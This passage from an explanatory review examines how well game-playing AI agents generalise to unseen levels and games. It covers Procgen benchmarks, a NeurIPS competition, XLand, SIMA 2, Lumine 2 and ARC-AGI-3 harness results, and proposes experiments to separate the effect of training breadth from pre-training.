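Choosing at random what to practise in the simulation was barely better than behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, so most of IMAC's improvement came from how it chose what to practise. The paper claims a 35% gain in Maze over the best method without a simulation, but that method, a decision transformer, scored 4.32, which makes the gain 25%.

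IMAC's agents were still weak, scoring 6.20 in CoinRun, where a blind agent gets about 5 and PPO reached 8.6 in Raileanu and Fergus's runs. However, PPO had 25 million steps of real play and could learn from its own mistakes. The imagined levels are also less novel than they sound, since each starts from an image of a training level and lasts at most 22 steps.

CQL, IQL and BCQ are offline reinforcement learning methods, which are meant to improve on recorded play by learning which actions lead to higher returns. All three did worse than behavioural cloning in every game, though Güzel and colleagues selected some of the games because offline methods had done badly on them in an earlier benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues. The methods may have failed partly because an agent that learns from recordings can't try an action to check whether its estimated value is right.

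How the agents chose actions may be another reason. Methods that learn action values usually play greedily, and these three scored about as badly in Miner and Heist as Keshari's greedy PPO agents (0.60 and 0.45). If the offline agents also got stuck repeating failed actions, their scores understate what they learned from the recordings.

### A competition with hidden games

Researchers often tune a new algorithm on the same Procgen games they use to evaluate it. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a NeurIPS 2020 competition that guarded against this with four hidden games. Teams submitted training code instead of finished agents. The organisers ran the code separately on each of the 16 public games and the four hidden ones, for 8 million steps and at most two hours, then tested the resulting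 agents on 1,000 random levels.

The hidden games therefore tested whether an algorithm could learn an unfamiliar game, not whether a trained agent could play one. In the generalisation track, agents had 200 training levels per game. In the other track, which measured how quickly they learned, the number of levels was unlimited. These are the mean normalised returns over all 20 games, taken from the best of three trials:

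| Team | Main algorithm | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Alpha | not given | 0.519 | 0.707 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI won the generalisation track by a clear margin of 0.08. The gaps between second and third place and between fourth and fifth were 0.01 or less, too small to mean much with three trials. The final ranking combines hidden and public games, so it doesn't show how well the entries did on the hidden games alone.

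The second-place entry, MSRL, used standard PPO according to the results table and the team's own account, though one passage of the competition report lists PPG. The team added an L2 penalty, enlarged the network and tuned the settings extensively. These changes raised the score from the baseline's 0.200 to 0.529, a much larger gain than the winner's lead over MSRL. An improvement over a poorly tuned PPO is therefore weak evidence for a new algorithm.

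TRI's winning entry also combined a single-network version of PPG with random image shifts in the auxiliary phase, rescaled rewards and a penalty for doing nothing, so the competition can't show how much PPG itself contributed.

Learning quickly and generalising from few levels were also partly separate skills. MSRL came second with 200 levels but seventh with unlimited levels, while another entrant, João Schapke, came eighth with 200 and second with unlimited levels. Gamma's agents had the same trouble with greedy play that Keshari later measured, getting stuck when a wrong action left them in the same place. But sampling from the policy was too random and often killed the character, so the team kept some randomness while making likely actions even likelier, which improved scores in every game.

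### How recent scores compare

Studies from 2026 report some higher scores on Procgen, but not for the same task. The table gives normalised returns on new levels, along with the score of PPO with an ordinary convolutional network in the same study. All of these agents trained on 200 levels per game:

| Method | Year | Statistic | Score | PPO in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAAC | 2021 | Mean | 0.50 | 0.31 |
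| Sparse masked attention | 2026 | Mean | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Impoola with sharper images | 2026 | Interquartile mean | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | 2026 | Mean | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | 2026 | Interquartile mean | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Impoola's 0.67 is the highest of these scores, but its study used wider networks and sharper images, which explain much of the difference. Even ordinary PPO reached 0.53 there, about twice its interquartile mean in the Q-learning study. The score for sparse masked attention averages only ten of the 16 games.

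The interquartile mean can also differ noticeably from the ordinary mean. For IDAAC, the mean of the middle half of its 16 game averages is about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for all 16. This is only an approximation, because the proper calculation uses individual runs. It suggests that IDAAC, with a standard-width network and standard images, did about as well as the best wide IMPALA-CNN with PPO.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the stabilised Q-learning method, which trains a group of networks. For each learning target, one network chooses the action and another estimates its value, so that the same error doesn't affect both. It also resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. The method did well in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards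 are frequent, but Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

Chen and colleagues compare their method only with PPO. PPO scored about the same in their study as in Raileanu and Fergus's, so a rough comparison between the two studies is reasonable. In that comparison, the new method's mean of 0.40 is below PPG's 0.45 and IDAAC's 0.50, though both methods are at least five years older.

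## Agents trained on many games

Each of the Procgen agents learned a single game. If training on more levels makes it harder for an agent to rely on the details of one level, training on more games should do the same for the details of one game. Some researchers have generated huge numbers of small tasks and trained agents on them from scratch. Others have started with a model already trained on text and images, then trained it on recordings of people playing games.

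### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a team at DeepMind presented XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. The agent receives its goal, such as being near a purple sphere, as part of its input. By the end of training, each agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The team then tested the agents, with no further training, on generated tasks they had never played and on games designed by people, such as hide and seek. The agents earned some reward on all the generated test tasks except a handful that people couldn't solve either. Earning some reward is a low standard, but agents that had overfitted as badly as those trained on a few CoinRun levels would probably have earned nothing on more of the tasks.

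DeepMind's next agent of this kind was AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). It has a memory and gets several tries at each new task, whose rules may be partly hidden. Its weights stay fixed during these tries, but it improved from one to the next about as quickly as human players. When the rules keep changing in training, an agent benefits from testing its guesses before settling on a plan, which a Procgen agent that has memorised its levels has no reason to do.

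Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) made a similar attempt in two dimensions with *Kinetix*, which builds physics puzzles out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. They trained an agent with PPO on tens of millions of these puzzles, then tested it on 74 hand-made levels. It solved some of them without having trained on them. With further training on a hand-made level, it generally did better than an agent that learned the level from scratch, and it solved some levels that agents starting from scratch never did.

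Hand-made levels are a useful check, because the Frogs agents that Justesen and colleagues trained on generated levels won none of the hand-made ones. However, the hand-made Kinetix levels use the same parts, colours and goal as the generated ones, and the main agents received a list of the shapes instead of an image. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer to new layouts and mechanisms, but not to new artwork. In all three projects, the researchers tested their own agents in the same world where the agents had been trained.

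### SIMA 2 in two unfamiliar games

Commercial games differ from one another much more than XLand tasks do. Julian Togelius, a professor who studies AI in games, said in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He called SIMA 2, a more recent attempt, an interesting result.

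*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that receives screen images and instructions in ordinary language, and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. The team built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models that can also process images. They trained it mostly on recordings of people playing three research environments and seven commercial games, including *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in the same ten environments.

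The team tested SIMA 2 on two held-out games, *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first sold in June 2024, and *Minecraft*. The *Minecraft* test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 may have failed from many of the starting configurations, so its success rate across all attempts could be below 52%. The team reports that its success rate was more than 10% above SIMA 1's in each game, apparently meaning percentage points.

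For comparison, people who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts about 19% of the time on 16 of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% on 25 *ASKA* tasks. The SIMA Team suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time human player, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agent more often failed because it explored badly. People also learned the games within two or three tasks.

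The team also tried SIMA 2 in *The Gunk*, a story-driven game whose main tool is a suction device unlike anything in the agent's training. The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person gave it instructions. It worked out how to use the device partly by reading the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. The demonstration is impressive, but the person supplied much of the plan, and there is no success rate to compare with other agents.

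SIMA 2 needed training on gameplay as well as pre-training. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. But this comparison covers only the games used in training, so it doesn't measure how much of SIMA 2's skill in *ASKA* or *Minecraft* came from playing other games.

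Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 doesn't answer this either, because SIMA 2 started from a much more capable model, trained on one more game, and had a stage of reinforcement learning.

### Lumine 2 and its unseen titles

Lumine 2, released in December 2026 by a team led by Weihao Tan at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, trained on many more games. It builds on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The team's paper, *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), reports training data of over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, or about 75 hours per game on average.

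Its best-known result is finishing the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a game it trained on, in 23.7 hours. A more relevant result for generalisation is that it also finished the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion that was absent from its training data. An expansion brings new missions and places but keeps most of the controls, menus and artwork, so it is closer to a large set of held-out levels than to a new game. The team also reports hours of meaningful progress in games the agent had never trained on, including *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*. That is a harder test, but "meaningful progress" is a much looser measure than finishing a story, and all of these results are the team's own.

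Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, a report for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, notes that the agent's performance varies from game to game and that it can be rather clumsy. The team measured five skills separately: close combat, shooting, using menus, navigation and driving. According to Head Topics' summary of the AUTOMATON report, the first stage of training on gameplay improved all five, while further training helped with most tasks but made shooting worse.

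According to Zou, memory and learning from earlier events in the game have replaced low-level control as the main obstacles. The agent keeps 24 seconds of recent images and a few minutes of older history, but a player who discovers a new rule in the first hour of a game needs to remember it for much longer. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which announces the company's own agent, also lists short memory as a limitation but still describes precise control as an open problem.

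The first Lumine agent complicates the case for training on many games. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent trained only on *Genshin Impact* that, without further training, completed the opening chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which lasts about five hours, and a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves*. Both games resemble *Genshin Impact* in many ways, and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the same studio. Even so, an agent trained on one Procgen game would have no realistic chance of comparable success in another. Lumine's pre-trained model or its human recordings must account for much of the difference, because the agent was not trained on a broad range of games.

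### Why these tests differ from Procgen

A PPO agent in Procgen starts from random weights and learns only from its own play. SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 learn mainly by imitation, so people have shown them how to open a menu, climb a ledge or recover from a wrong turn. Imitation does not guarantee transfer, since agents that copied recorded play in Procgen did poorly on new levels. But those agents were trained only on recordings from 200 levels of one game.

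Knowledge from the web can also make objects familiar to an agent before it encounters them in a game. When the SIMA Team asked SIMA 2 to find a campfire in *ASKA*, the agent had never seen that game's campfires, but Gemini had presumably learned from many pictures and descriptions of fires. A Procgen agent has no such knowledge and learns to recognise a saw only as a pattern of pixels that tends to come before the end of an episode. Pre-trained agents are more like the human players studied by Dubey and colleagues, who relied on prior knowledge and took far longer to finish a simple game when its objects no longer looked familiar. Testing SIMA 2 with similarly disguised objects would show how much it depends on this knowledge.

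An agent's underlying model may have learned about a game that is missing from the agent's gameplay recordings. *Minecraft* is a clear example, because the web is full of guides to it. The SIMA Team chose it partly to test whether the agent could use what Gemini had already learned. *ASKA* is a better test of generalisation to an unfamiliar game because it is recent and less has been written about it.

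Instructions can also tell an agent which goal to pursue. The CoinRun agent had to infer its goal from rewards that were consistent with reaching either the coin or the right-hand wall. An agent told to "get the coin" doesn't face that ambiguity, provided it understands the words. Success in an unseen game with instructions therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning has stopped producing substitute goals.

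### Do language models fail at unfamiliar games?

Togelius and colleagues were much more pessimistic in a 2026 paper. As quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they write that when a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They propose testing whether a system can play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store after no more practice than a person would need. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* puts this at perhaps tens of hours per game. It also summarises their explanation that language models learn from text rather than from sequences of game situations and actions. The researchers argue that when such models do play a game well, they often depend on software built for that game.

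*VideoGameBench* (2025) tested seven models on three secret games, and none reached the first checkpoint in any of them. Each model had only one run per game, and all seven models are now old. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven models on 100 generated games, and even the best scored less than 10% of the human average on most of them.

*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small, cheap models on a new strategy game. When two of them answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal. The researchers then restricted the models to legal moves, but random play still beat all four models tested this way. Two of the four tended to end their turns early, taking 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, against 2.8 for the random player. These models are far weaker than the best available, so the result can't support a claim about language models in general.

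The strongest evidence against "almost certain failure" comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an unpublished set of these games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

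| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The lowest score with the Provider Adapter is higher than the best score with the Standard harness. Much of what looked like an inability to learn new games was therefore difficulty keeping track of what the model had already worked out. This fits the Lumine 2 team's view that memory is now a main obstacle.

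The harness also affects comparisons between models. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol used the Standard harness. With that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. Which harness works better also depends on the model. *Game2Player* (2026) tested six models on 170 game tasks with two harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher with direct keyboard and mouse commands, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher with tools that translate its choices into game inputs.

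Togelius and colleagues' objection to game-specific software does not apply to either of Astra's two scores. The Standard harness is the same for every model, and the Provider Adapter manages memory but contains no solutions to particular games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up or failed.

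The general claim that language models fail at unseen games is therefore too strong. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are very different from the top 100 games on Steam. They are deterministic and have fixed goals, and the player has unlimited time to think between moves. ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The benchmark also has public games that show developers what to expect, so the hidden games may be new but of a partly familiar kind. A system could match Astra's result and still fail the proposed Steam test, because it can learn the rules of a small abstract game quickly and still be unable to play a fast 3D game for 30 hours.

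### Separating breadth from pre-training

Agents trained on many games can do things in an unfamiliar game that single-game agents almost never can, such as finding a named object or using a new menu. It is much less clear how much of this ability comes from the number of games, because the systems trained on the most games also tend to have more hours of play, larger networks and better pre-trained models.

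The first SIMA project came close to isolating the effect of training on many games. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that an agent trained on all but one of the project's games did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. This suggests that skills carry over between games, but the agent trained on several games also had more data in total, and its image-processing networks were pre-trained.

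*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to imitate players in 40,000 hours of online videos covering more than 1,000 games. A program worked out from the videos which buttons the players had pressed. According to the project page, the model's success rate on games outside this collection was, in the best case, 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of games from that of the amount of play, so a model trained on 40,000 hours of just ten games might have gained as much.

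To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would need to vary the number of training games, as Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of CoinRun levels. They could train the same network on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 games, with the same total hours of play each time, and test every version on the same unseen games without further training. Repeating this with random starting weights and with a pre-trained model would show whether breadth helps by itself or only when the agent can already recognise objects. The test set should include some games too recent to appear in the pre-training data, and the results should include the score of an agent that acts at random, as a baseline.

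Researchers could also recolour the training games or rearrange their levels and measure how much the agent's score falls on each version. SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 have played new games, but those games differed from the training games in appearance, layout and rules all at once. An agent that does well in some of them might still play much worse when a familiar game changes in one way, as the Atari agents did.
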